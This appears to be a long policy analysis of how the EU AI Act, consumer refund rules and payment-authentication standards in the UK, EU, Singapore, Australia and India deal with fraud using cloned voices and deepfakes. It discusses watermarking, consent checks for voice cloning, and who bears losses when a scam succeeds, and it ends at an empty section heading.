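Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act comes closest to what supporters of general AI law want. It requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty applies to narrow tools as well as general chatbots, and Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* lists voice cloners among the tools it could cover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) remove most of the doubt, because they list realistic speech in a specific person's voice as something a provider must mark. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act, but they do not bind courts.

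A provider can mark a file by attaching information to it (metadata) or hiding a pattern in the sound or image (a watermark), and must give people a way to detect the mark. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have accepted a voluntary code of practice as adequate for showing compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Breaches can cost a company 3 per cent of its turnover, according to the headline of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The marking duty has covered older systems only since 2 December 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains, so it is too early to look for an effect on fraud.

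Providers add the mark to AI-generated content, so a fraudster need not cooperate or even know about it. A criminal who clones a voice with a compliant service therefore sends out marked audio by default. People often object that no fraudster would label a fake, but this is true only of labels that users must add themselves.

A mark on AI-generated content helps only if someone looks for it. The Commission treats a person's "first exposure" to the information in the mark as the moment they decide to check the content. The finance director in Singapore would have needed to suspect his colleagues' faces before a detection tool could help him, and by then he could have phoned one of them. WhatsApp and Zoom did not create the content, so the Act does not require them to look for marks or preserve them, though the Commission encourages them to.

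Banks are better placed than individuals to detect AI-generated content, because they could scan every call to their voice-recognition lines and every selfie from a new applicant without suspecting anyone in particular. The AI Act obliges providers to make detection possible but does not oblige banks to use it. A financial supervisor could impose that obligation. This seems to be the most promising way to combine the two kinds of law, but it would need a detection method that works across providers. The guidelines call for such a method, although it is not expected to exist immediately.

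Marks would not help the police find the criminal. In the Commission's view, marks should record how content was made without processing information about who made it. That protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also means that a marked recording identifies, at most, the service that produced it.

A missing mark proves nothing, because there are several lawful ways for a fake to lack one:

- Free and open-source systems must mark their output, but someone who publishes only a model, without a complete system around it, has no duty under Article 50. A criminal can download the model and run it privately. On paper, the criminal may then become the provider of a new system, with a duty to mark its output.
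- A foreign company that does not offer its tool in the EU does not come under the Act merely because someone uses the output there without its permission.
- Speech tools that let people with disabilities communicate in a customised voice are exempt if they do not change the meaning of what the person is expressing.

### Whether watermarks survive

Even a marked recording may lose its mark. Metadata disappears when someone plays a file aloud and records it again. Watermarks are harder to remove, but in the 2025 paper *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Yizhu Wen and colleagues rebuilt nine audio watermarking schemes from public code and found that none withstood all 22 types of removal attack they tried. Some attacks altered the signal, some imitated the effect of playing the sound in a room, and others passed it through other AI models.

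Even an imperfect watermark could let a bank catch criminals who had not thought to remove it, provided it survived an ordinary phone call. But a careful criminal will choose the attack most likely to work, so each scheme's weakest point matters more than its average performance.

The Commission defines robustness to include resistance to deliberate attacks as well as common alterations. However, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take account of cost and the accepted state of the art. A provider whose watermark fails under attack could therefore still comply if nothing on the market does better. The duty should become stricter as the technology improves, without any amendment to the Act.

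### Labels and AI callers

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who deploys AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, in a way that people notice without special software. The Commission interprets "deep fake" to include realistic depictions of people who do not exist but plausibly could, so an AI-generated face for a synthetic identity would count.

Under the exclusion for personal use, someone who clones a relative's voice once to steal from the family might not have to label the deepfake. A full-time fraudster must, because the Commission considers an activity professional if it brings regular economic benefit. The distinction has no practical importance, since neither will add a label and both are already guilty of fraud.

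Labels from honest users could help indirectly if the public learned to expect them, but they might also make unlabelled deepfakes more credible. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false news headlines carried warnings, readers became more likely to believe false headlines without them. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect for voice calls.

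The Article 50(1) disclosure duty for AI callers may become more useful as criminals automate their calls. It requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and the Commission expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. A scammer who builds a calling operation on a compliant commercial service would have to bypass that disclosure. The duty does not cover a human scammer who plays cloned clips to the victim, because the victim is dealing with a person. The provider of the cloning tool must still mark those clips, and the scammer must, in theory, label them as deepfakes.

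### The ban on deceptive systems and the missing duty to check consent

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, including systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidance on this ban gives the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and scam people, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

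That example is close to the frauds that banks face. A company that deliberately marketed such a chatbot would break the law. The ban probably does not cover an ordinary voice-cloning service, because the service only produces speech, and its customers decide whether to deceive anyone with it. Criminals would face an administrative fine under the ban, but their offences already carry prison sentences.

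The 2026 amendment shows that legislators can go further. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and in some cases holds the maker responsible for what users do. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, a company may not market a system if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent them. The company must also be able to correct reported misuse.

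The Act contains no equivalent for voice cloning. Article 50 requires a provider to mark a cloned voice, but not to ask whether the speaker agreed. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so data protection law requires a legal basis for using it and may require consent, but it does not prescribe a technical check.

Most of the voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed in March 2025 did very little voluntarily to prevent misuse. Four of the six products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical means of making sure that the speaker had agreed, and researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio. These companies typically asked users only to confirm, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps that made misuse harder. The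 sample is small, and some of the companies may have tightened their checks since.

A better consent check might ask the speaker to read out a randomly chosen sentence and compare that reading with the recording to be cloned. This is a form of authentication, and a cloned voice can fool it, as it can fool a bank's voice recognition. A criminal could clone the voice using a service with weak checks, then use the clone to read the sentence to a service with stricter ones. One company's safeguards therefore depend partly on those of its competitors, which is a good reason to bind all of them by law.

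The rule on intimate images would not apply neatly to cloned voices, however. Software can often recognise an intimate image from its content, but a cloned voice asking for an urgent money transfer may use the same words as an actor in a radio play. A provider would have to check consent before making the clone, since it could not reliably identify harmful recordings afterwards.

### What the makers of general-purpose models must do

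The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties have little to do with fraud.

Article 55 is more relevant. It applies to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations. Their providers must test the models against attack, assess and mitigate risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security or to society as a whole that can spread at scale. A model that let criminals run convincing scams in every European language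 might qualify. The Financial Stability Board's chair has called for models to be released safely, and Article 55 is the kind of law that could bring that about, while bank supervisors have nothing comparable.

The Article 55 duty misses much of the technology used in AI-enabled fraud. A voice-cloning model is usually too narrow to meet the definition of a general-purpose model, and it needs far less computing power to train than a frontier model. Article 55 may therefore cover the model that writes a scammer's script but not the one that supplies the voice. Article 50 applies only to AI systems, not to the models they are built on, although the Commission suggests that providers of the largest models could use marking as one way to reduce systemic risk.

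### India's labelling rules and laws on likeness

India has gone further than the EU in requiring tools to block certain requests. Under its amended rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, services that let people create or alter synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material. This includes content that misrepresents a real person's identity or voice in a way likely to deceive. Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label, which for audio means a spoken notice at the start, and permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media companies must also ask users whether what they upload is synthetic.

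On paper, this is close to the duty missing from the AI Act, because it requires the provider to prevent deceptive voice clones as well as mark them. A European consent rule would have the same difficulty, since the service cannot tell from a recording how the customer will use it. The rules also apply only to intermediaries, so they do not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

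Other legislators have focused on protecting the person whose face or voice criminals copy. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects every individual's voice as well as their name and image. It also makes companies liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A voice-cloning company can often truthfully answer that its tool mainly serves audiobook publishers and podcasters.

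Denmark is pursuing a broader right. McConvey (2026), in *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*, places it among several governments considering stronger protection for faces and voices. The Danish government's original 2025 proposal would have stopped people from publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of others without their consent. This could help against fake investment advertisements that use a celebrity's face, which platforms would have to take down. It would do little about private phone calls, because the imitation is not shared publicly.

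As a remedy for fraud, likeness laws also give the claim to the wrong person. In the Singapore case, the claim would belong to the executives whose faces the criminals copied, not to the company that nearly lost half a million dollars. To collect anything, the executives would have to find the criminals or show that the toolmaker was responsible.

### The gap at identity verification

Article 50 covers the making of fakes. The Act could also have regulated the checks that fakes are meant to defeat, by listing them as high-risk systems. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document their testing and make the systems accurate and resistant to attack. But the list covers only remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement. It expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a bank's face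 match at login.

Julia Jakimenko's *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (2026), published in the trade newspaper American Banker in August, argued that this leaves a gaping hole and urged American bankers to learn from it. According to ValidSoft's *The Next Wave of Bank Fraud Won't Trip a Single Anti-Deepfake Rule* (2026), she considers labelling useful against content meant to deceive the public, but the Act does not require vendors of identity checks to show that their products resist manipulation. Jakimenko founded and runs Cyberette, a media forensics company backed by the Dutch bank Rabobank, as American Banker's *Julia Jakimenko* notes, and ValidSoft sells voice authentication and the detection of synthetic speech. Both companies would probably gain customers from a rule requiring banks or their suppliers to prove resistance to deepfakes.

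The text of the Act supports the legal point, despite their interest. The two cases ValidSoft takes from the article are less conclusive. In one, a fraudster in the Netherlands merged stolen passport photographs with his own face and used the results to open dozens of accounts. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* reports 46 accounts at ABN AMRO, apparently in the same case. In the other, a journalist got into his own account with a cloned voice. ValidSoft says the bank was American, but the description closely resembles Joseph Cox's experiment at Lloyds in Britain.

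Banking law covers the category that the Dutch fraud exploited, although ValidSoft says "no regulation covers" it. European banks must identify new customers under anti-money-laundering law, and under the European Banking Authority's 2022 guidelines on remote onboarding, they should use liveness detection when no employee takes part. For payments, the EU's technical standards on strong customer authentication require firms to ensure a "very low probability" that a biometric reader will accept the wrong person. This requirement does not mention AI, and it is arguably stricter than what the AI Act would have required, because it specifies a result.

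The Dutch case suggests that a check can fail to work even when the law requires it. Banking law puts the duty on the bank, which often buys its face-matching software from a vendor and may be unable to test it properly. Adding the check to the high-risk list would have put duties on the vendor too, including proving that the check worked. A supervisor can achieve something similar by telling banks what to demand from vendors, but each bank then has to make those demands itself.

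The exclusion of fraud detection is easier to defend. The AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but the same entry in its list exempts those that detect financial fraud. This spares banks a good deal of paperwork for the transaction monitoring that catches mule accounts and unusual transfers. However, the exemption does not extend to emotion recognition, which the Act lists separately as high-risk and defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act could therefore burden software that infers from a customer's voice that they are frightened or under pressure from a scammer, one of the few tools that might help a customer whom a criminal has deceived into paying.

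Jakimenko's objection is stronger outside banking. A mobile operator that replaces a SIM card after a video selfie, or a letting agent that checks a tenant's passport online, may rely on the same kind of face match as a bank. Neither has to meet the EU's payment standards, and the AI Act does not require the vendor to show that the match resists deepfakes. A criminal who gets a replacement SIM card can receive the one-time passcodes that a bank sends to the real customer, so a weak check by the mobile operator can undermine the bank's authentication.

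## The case for making banks, telecoms and platforms pay for losses

Some people want the law to decide who pays when a fraud succeeds, and to let the firms that pay choose their own defences. They would rely less on supervisors' lists of approved methods and on duties for toolmakers.

The idea comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In payment fraud, that party will often be a bank. It can compare a transfer with millions of others, hold it for a few hours, or refuse to open an account for a suspected money mule, while the customer has only the phone call to go on. A bank that bears the loss has a reason to buy any defence that costs less than the fraud it prevents. If criminals switch from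 forged emails to cloned voices, the bank's losses rise, so it has a reason to respond before a supervisor issues a circular.

That reasoning assumes that the bank pays even if it did nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. Under fault-based liability, such as the Philippine restitution rule, a firm pays only if it fell below a standard, so somebody must set that standard and keep it up to date.

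Sharing a loss also weakens the incentive to prevent it, because each bank gains only from controls that cost less than its share of the losses they prevent. Suppose a new control costs £70 and prevents £100 of fraud. A bank that bore the whole loss would adopt it, but if the sending and receiving banks split every loss equally, either would spend £70 to save £50. Lawmakers may still want to share losses, because the sending bank knows the payer's habits, while the receiving bank can see strangers' money arriving in an account and leaving within minutes.

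Customers can sometimes prevent a loss at lower cost than any firm can. A parent who gets a call in their child's voice can hang up and ring the child, though a frightened parent may not think of it. The case for moving losses to firms is therefore strongest where customers' care does little to prevent fraud, and better voice clones probably make such situations more common.

Opponents expect customers to take less care once they know they will get their money back, and they expect some customers to invent frauds. They also expect banks to protect themselves by closing accounts and blocking legitimate payments. Britain has run the fullest test of these predictions.

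### Britain's refund rules

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, the rules apply when someone deceives a customer into paying an account the customer doesn't control, and either the recipient is not the person the customer meant to pay or the money is not for the purpose the customer intended. The rules apply whatever technique the criminal used and whomever they pretended to be.

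The victim's bank pays first, normally within five business days, and then recovers half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator allows it to refuse a careless customer only if the carelessness amounts to gross negligence. The bank cannot refuse on that ground, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

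The rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a British company as large as the one that nearly lost US$499,000 in Singapore would not qualify. They exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and ordinary disputes about goods.

Customers also have only 13 months to notify their bank. This limit may matter most for investment scams. Frontier Economics cites data from Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggesting that these scams can take an average of up to 18 months to come to light.

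In the first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms refunded £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in the claims that qualified. Frontier Economics puts the rate at 65 per cent, up from 54 per cent before the rules, because it also counts most of the losses that the rules exclude. The lower figure is probably the better guide to a customer's chance of getting money back after a scam. The rate also ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because firms recorded their data differently.

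### Did paying make banks better at stopping fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that customers lost about 21 per cent less to these scams over Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer network, in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116, so lower payment activity does not explain the drop.

Because the rules applied to every firm at once, the evaluators had no comparison group and relied instead on differences between firms. Before the rules, receiving banks generally paid nothing, so the new duty to cover half the loss gave them a new reason to act. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most, and some not at all. Chance alone is unlikely to explain falls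 of more than half at all five of the worst firms, although firms with unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average anyway.

Firms also reported adding payment holds, specialist teams, behavioural analytics and closer monitoring of incoming money, roughly as the economic argument predicts. Many told the evaluators that the refund rules had motivated or hastened this work. The regulator's published comparisons of firms' fraud records seem to have had little effect, which suggests that firms respond more to having to pay refunds than to bad publicity. However, the evaluators did not analyse scams that used AI separately. This evidence makes it plausible that firms that pay for losses will keep up with new attacks, but nobody has tested this directly.

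Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses to international scams, which the rules exclude, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since well before the rules took effect.

The costs and benefits are close. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts £39 million on the assumption that the rules caused the whole rise in international scams. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the rules probably did more good than harm, because fraud would otherwise have grown and because the figures leave out victims' distress.

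### Careless customers, false claims and blocked payments

There is little evidence that refunds make people careless. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, and the share has fallen. But this is a weak test, because firms told the evaluators that the caution rule is hard to use even when they doubt that a customer took care. Also, only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund rules existed, so people could still become less careful as awareness spreads.

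Confirmed false claims are also rare, at 0.5 per cent of claims by value. A few firms suspect that the number of false claims has risen, but say they lack the evidence to reject them.

There is less evidence about blocked payments. Checks have become more intrusive, mainly for cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected mules and customers who may be vulnerable, while use of Faster Payments has kept growing. Frontier Economics did not estimate the cost of the delays. The regulator had earlier put it at £6 million to £25 million a year, and subtracting that from the evaluators' final range would leave the scheme between a loss of £29 million and a gain of £2 million. The result depends heavily on how much fraud would have grown without the rules, which nobody can observe.

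There is less data on account closures than on the other objections. Firms warned that they or others might stop serving riskier customers. The evaluators found no clear evidence of lasting harm, but they had only one year to examine. Some small firms are under real pressure, including one whose annual refund costs rose by 2.6 per cent of revenue.

The refund rules also leave out companies that could have stopped the fraud earlier. About 30 per cent of British losses to these scams begin on online platforms and 31 per cent with phone calls and texts, yet only banks and payment firms pay. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator called on technology and telecoms companies to help tackle fraud and promised data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. The economic argument supports going further and making a platform bear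 some of the loss if it could remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank could spot the resulting payment.

### Singapore and Australia

Singapore makes telecoms companies pay for losses, but only for a narrow kind of fraud. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, which MAS and the telecoms regulator brought into effect in December 2024, assigns each loss in a fixed order. If the bank failed in any of its listed duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met all its duties but the mobile operator failed in one of its own, the operator pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

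The bank's duties include a 12-hour pause on high-risk activity after someone activates a new digital security token, real-time alerts, a kill switch, and monitoring for accounts being rapidly emptied. The telecom operator must accept texts with a named sender only from authorised senders, and must filter out texts containing known malicious links. It has no duties concerning phone calls. It also pays nothing when the bank has failed in its duties too, which weakens the operator's incentive to meet its own.

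The framework covers customers who follow a link to a fake website or app and enter credentials that criminals then use to take their money. It excludes payments the customer approved and credentials the customer gave away over the phone, which rules out nearly every fraud in which a cloned voice persuades the customer. The framework is also a closed list of duties, so the authorities must keep it current, as the BSP must with its circulars. Although it allocates losses, it does little to test the economic argument.

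Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 as an amendment to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. A minister designates the industries it covers, and the government said it would start with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Designated firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, among other duties, and face penalties that can exceed A$50 million for serious breaches. A victim can complain to the firm and then to an external dispute-resolution body, or sue for damages.

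No firm in Australia pays automatically. The victim has to establish that a bank, telecom operator or platform failed to take "reasonable steps", and a court can divide the loss among the firms that failed. Because "reasonable steps" is an open standard, what counts as reasonable can change as voice cloning spreads, without an amendment to the law. In principle this gives Australia some of the flexibility expected under the economic argument, but it also leaves everyone uncertain. A victim who has lost a few thousand dollars may struggle to find out what three different companies did, and the firms will not know exactly what they owe until a few cases have been decided.

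### The EU's refund for bank impersonation

The EU is about to adopt stricter liability for one type of scam in its Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of the 2015 directive. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, approved the agreed text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament will vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months after that, according to the software company Finologee. Victims will therefore have no claim under it before the autumn of 2028.

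In the agreed text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, Article 59 applies when a fraudster pretends to be a consumer's own bank, "using communication channels attributed to" that bank, and so manipulates the consumer into approving a payment. The bank must refund the full amount, with no cap or excess, if the consumer notifies it without undue delay and reports the fraud to the police. It must pay or justify its refusal within 15 business days of receiving the notice and the police report. It can refuse only for fraud or gross negligence, which it has to prove. The recitals, which guide interpretation, suggest weighing how new and complex the fraud was, and this should help consumers fooled by a good voice clone.

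Parliament's earlier, broader wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered fraudsters posing as "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature", which would have included fake police officers and tax officials. According to the recitals to the final text, refunding every fraud would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less vigilant. The first year of British evidence confirms neither concern. Firms' total refund costs did not rise, but because public awareness was low, the effect on vigilance remains unclear.

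For other authorised frauds, the regulation makes a bank pay only if it made a mistake. Under Article 65, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it does not, the customer bears no loss. An unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion. Under Article 83, the customer's bank must refund a payment if it cannot provide evidence that both banks monitored it. The banks bear the burden of proof in both cases, which makes these rules much easier to use than Australia's.

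The text also tries to limit account closures. A bank may not drop a customer solely because another bank has shared a suspicion, without assessing the information itself. A receiving bank has to return money only when the reasons to suspect fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". The drafters set this high threshold to discourage banks from dropping customers.

### When a platform pays

The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* said that online platforms would be liable to banks that had refunded customers if the platforms had been told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This is the first EU rule to make platforms liable for payment losses so directly, but Article 78 limits that liability in ways that matter for AI-enabled fraud.

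The platform compensates the bank, and only for sums the bank had to refund as unauthorised payments or under Article 59. If criminals put a copy of a bank's login page on a social network, the bank reports it, and the network leaves it up, a customer may then enter their password there and lose money. The bank refunds the customer and recovers the sum from the network. If the criminals instead post a deepfake of a politician recommending an investment, and the customer willingly sends money, the bank usually owes no refund, so it has nothing to recover. The platform therefore owes nothing under this clause for the type of scam that accounts for most AI-related losses in the FBI's data. Very large platforms must instead ask financial advertisers for proof that they are authorised, and refuse advertisements from those who do not provide it.

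The regulation requires telecoms companies to take measures to detect and prevent impersonation, including faked caller numbers, but it does not itself make them pay for losses. It leaves any claim by a bank against them to national law.

### One cloned voice under seven sets of rules

Suppose a criminal clones a child's voice and phones the parent, claiming to be in trouble and to need the equivalent of €5,000. In the banking app, the parent uses a genuine face scan to approve a transfer to a stranger's account in the same country. The table shows who bears the loss, and who would bear it if the clone imitated an employee of the parent's bank and nothing else changed.

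| Rules | Cloned child | Cloned bank employee | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The two banks, half each, less an excess of up to £100 | The same | The scam definition, which ignores whom the caller imitates |
| EU, current directive | Parent | Parent | The parent consented to the payment |
| EU, agreed regulation | Parent, unless a bank failed to monitor or ignored good reasons for suspicion | Parent's bank, if the call seemed to come through the bank's own channel | Articles 59, 65 and 83 |
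| Singapore | Parent | Parent | The exclusion of payments the customer approved |
| Australia, designated firms | Parent, unless a firm failed to take reasonable steps | The same | The duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams |
| Philippines | Probably the parent, unless a bank failed to hold a payment it had to hold | Probably the same | The definition of social engineering, which requires stolen credentials |
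| India | Parent | Parent | The compensation clause, which covers payments that break the authentication rules |

The valid face scan does not help the parent in any of these jurisdictions, and in India it nearly rules out full compensation, because the bank owes that only if it broke the authentication rules. In 2026 the Reserve Bank of India announced a plan to pay victims of small frauds up to ₹25,000, which would cover at most about a twentieth of this loss. None of these schemes charges the company whose software cloned the voice.

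Who the caller pretends to be clearly affects the refund only under the EU's new regulation, and even there the number on the screen matters more than the voice. A fraudster who perfectly cloned the voice of the parent's usual bank adviser but called from an unknown mobile would probably not be using a channel "attributed to" the bank, so the parent might get nothing. A stranger with an unconvincing voice who faked the bank's number would trigger the refund. Parliament's earlier wording would have covered both calls, because it required only that the fraudster use the bank's name. But it would not have helped a parent who believed they were talking to their child, since a child is not a public or private "entity".

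That parent's best hope under the regulation is to ask whether both banks monitored the transfer and whether anything besides its size looked suspicious. If it was an instant payment, the parent's bank had only seconds to decide and no duty to contact them first. Spending limits might help more, because an increase requested remotely takes effect after four hours by default, which gives the parent time to call the child.

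The outcome changes again if the fake bank employee persuades the parent to read out login details and uses them to make the transfer. In the EU the payment is unauthorised, and in the Philippines the restitution rule applies. In Singapore the parent still bears the loss, at least under the framework, because the parent gave the details by phone.

European victims may wait longer for such refunds in future. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her details on a copy of her bank's website. The court ruled in October that under the current directive her bank must refund her immediately even if it thinks she was grossly negligent, but may then try to recover the money from her. Article 56 of the new regulation allows a bank to withhold a refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, if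 it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence.

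## Whether rules should name the technology: India, Singapore, the EU and Vietnam

In India and the Philippines, a defrauded customer's refund can depend on whether the bank followed the authentication rules, so the wording of those rules matters to customers too. Most supervisors use a mix of rules that name methods and rules that state a result and let each bank decide how to reach it. Circular 1213 in the Philippines names a method when it gives voice recognition as an example of strong authentication.

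| Place | Applies from | Main requirement | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | September 2019 | Two independent factors from different categories, and for online payments a code tied to the amount and payee | The bank, within technical standards |
| Thailand | Mid-2023 | A face scan for mobile transfers of 50,000 baht or more | The central bank |
| Vietnam | July 2024 | A biometric match for online transfers above VND 10 million | The central bank |
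| Singapore | Phased in from July 2024 | No OTP at login for customers who have a digital token | MAS and the banks together |
| India | April 2026 | Two factors, one of them unique to the transaction | The bank |

### India's three principles

The Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's central bank, needed only seven pages for its Directions on authenticating digital payments. It issued them on 25 September 2025 and gave banks and payment firms until 1 April 2026 to comply. They replace eight circulars on card payments, the oldest from 2009, with three principles:

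- At least two distinct factors must authenticate every domestic digital payment, unless an exemption applies.
- At least one factor must be dynamic, meaning that the proof the customer sends is unique to that transaction. Payments with a physical card at a terminal are outside this principle.
- The factors must be robust, so that "compromise of one factor does not affect reliability of the other".

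The Directions mention neither AI nor liveness detection. In theory they do not need to, because the robustness principle requires one authentication factor to remain secure if the other fails, as it does when a criminal can fake a customer's face.

Read strictly, the same principle would rule out much current practice. Many people bank on the phone that receives their text messages, and malware that controls the phone may capture both the password and the OTP. But the Directions' definition of an authentication factor lists "SMS based OTP" alongside passwords, PINs, card hardware, software tokens and fingerprints. A bank that wants to keep texting codes could probably defend the practice by citing that definition.

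The principles are looser than the EU's in two other respects. The Directions do not expressly require the two factors to come from different categories, although the requirement for a dynamic factor rules out using just a password and a PIN online. They also allow a code that is unique to the transaction but not tied to the payee, so an Indian bank may text a random single-use number without telling the customer where the money is going.

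India's history weakens a common argument for principles-based rules, that freedom of choice produces a variety of defences. The Reserve Bank of India notes in its introduction that it never prescribed a particular authentication factor, yet the industry mainly adopted one-time passwords sent by text. Texting is cheap and works on any phone, and a bank that did the same as every other bank had little to justify. So although the rule named no technology, the country still came to depend heavily on a single weak one.

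Under the Directions, if a payment breaks the rules and causes a loss, the issuer (the firm that holds the customer's account) must compensate the customer in full "without demur". The customer need not prove that a better check would have stopped the fraud. But a texted one-time password complies with the rules, so a customer who reads one out to a fake bank employee gets no compensation under this clause.

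An issuer must also ensure that an authentication mechanism is robust "before deployment". The Directions do not require it to test again afterwards, which is a weakness because improved attacks could defeat a voice check that worked well when the bank installed it. The definition seems to discourage voice checks, however, because it describes biometrics as "device native", such as a phone's fingerprint reader, or based on Aadhaar, the national identity system. A voice template on a bank's own server is neither, though the list is not exhaustive.

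Issuers may also assess a payment by its location, the device, and the customer's habits and history, and ask for more evidence if it looks risky. They may use DigiLocker, the government's digital document store, to notify customers of high-risk payments and ask them to confirm. The Directions leave these measures optional, although they are the most likely to catch a payment by a deceived customer. Circular 1213, by contrast, requires real-time monitoring by larger firms.

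Several kinds of payment need no second factor, including small contactless payments, recurring payments after the first, road tolls, small offline payments, and some travel bookings with corporate cards. The principles do not cover cross-border payments either, but since 1 October 2026 card issuers have had to be able to validate one-off online card payments when the foreign merchant asks for authentication. A criminal with stolen card details can look for a merchant that does not ask. To guard against this, issuers need only a "risk-based mechanism", which the Directions do not describe.

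### Strong customer authentication in the EU

The EU splits its rule between a directive and a regulation. The second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, states the principle that banks must use strong customer authentication when a customer logs in to an account, makes an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, drafted detailed technical standards. The European Commission adopted them as a binding regulation that has applied since 14 September 2019, although supervisors in practice allowed until the end of 2020 for online card payments to comply.

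The standards name very few devices or products and mostly set properties that any method must have. A bank may accept an authentication code only once, must block access after at most five failed attempts, and must end an online session after five minutes without activity. A breach of one factor must not compromise the other. If both factors are on the same phone, the bank must keep them in separate secure environments. The Indian Directions do not cover this last point.

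The standards also exempt payments whose risk is low enough to justify skipping the check:

- contactless payments of up to €50, until the total since the last full check passes €150 or the customer has made five
- online payments of up to €30, with a similar limit of €100 or five payments
- payments to someone on a list of trusted payees that the customer has approved
- repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first
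- transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank
- fares and parking fees at unattended machines
- companies' secure payment systems that individual consumers cannot use

Under another exemption, a bank that analyses the risk of each payment may skip strong authentication for online transfers of up to €500 if fraud accounts for no more than 0.005 per cent of their value. The ceiling falls to €250 at 0.01 per cent and €100 at 0.015 per cent. The permitted rates are higher for card payments. A bank that exceeds its rate for two quarters in a row loses the exemption until its figures improve. If criminals found an AI technique that defeated a bank's risk analysis and pushed fraud above the permitted rate, the bank would have to return to strong authentication without any change to the rule. A numerical limit is much harder to satisfy through paperwork alone than India's call for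 robustness.

The EU has still produced lists. A June 2019 EBA opinion set out which methods could count as which authentication factor. It accepted a texted OTP as evidence of possession. It also accepted voice recognition, typing patterns and the angle at which someone holds a phone as biometrics, provided that the bank implemented them well. So the EU has the same outdated example as the Philippines, but it does less harm because the opinion ranks below the standards, which require a "very low probability" that the bank accepts the wrong person. A bank whose voice check had let in a clone could not rely on the list alone.

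### What dynamic linking can and cannot stop

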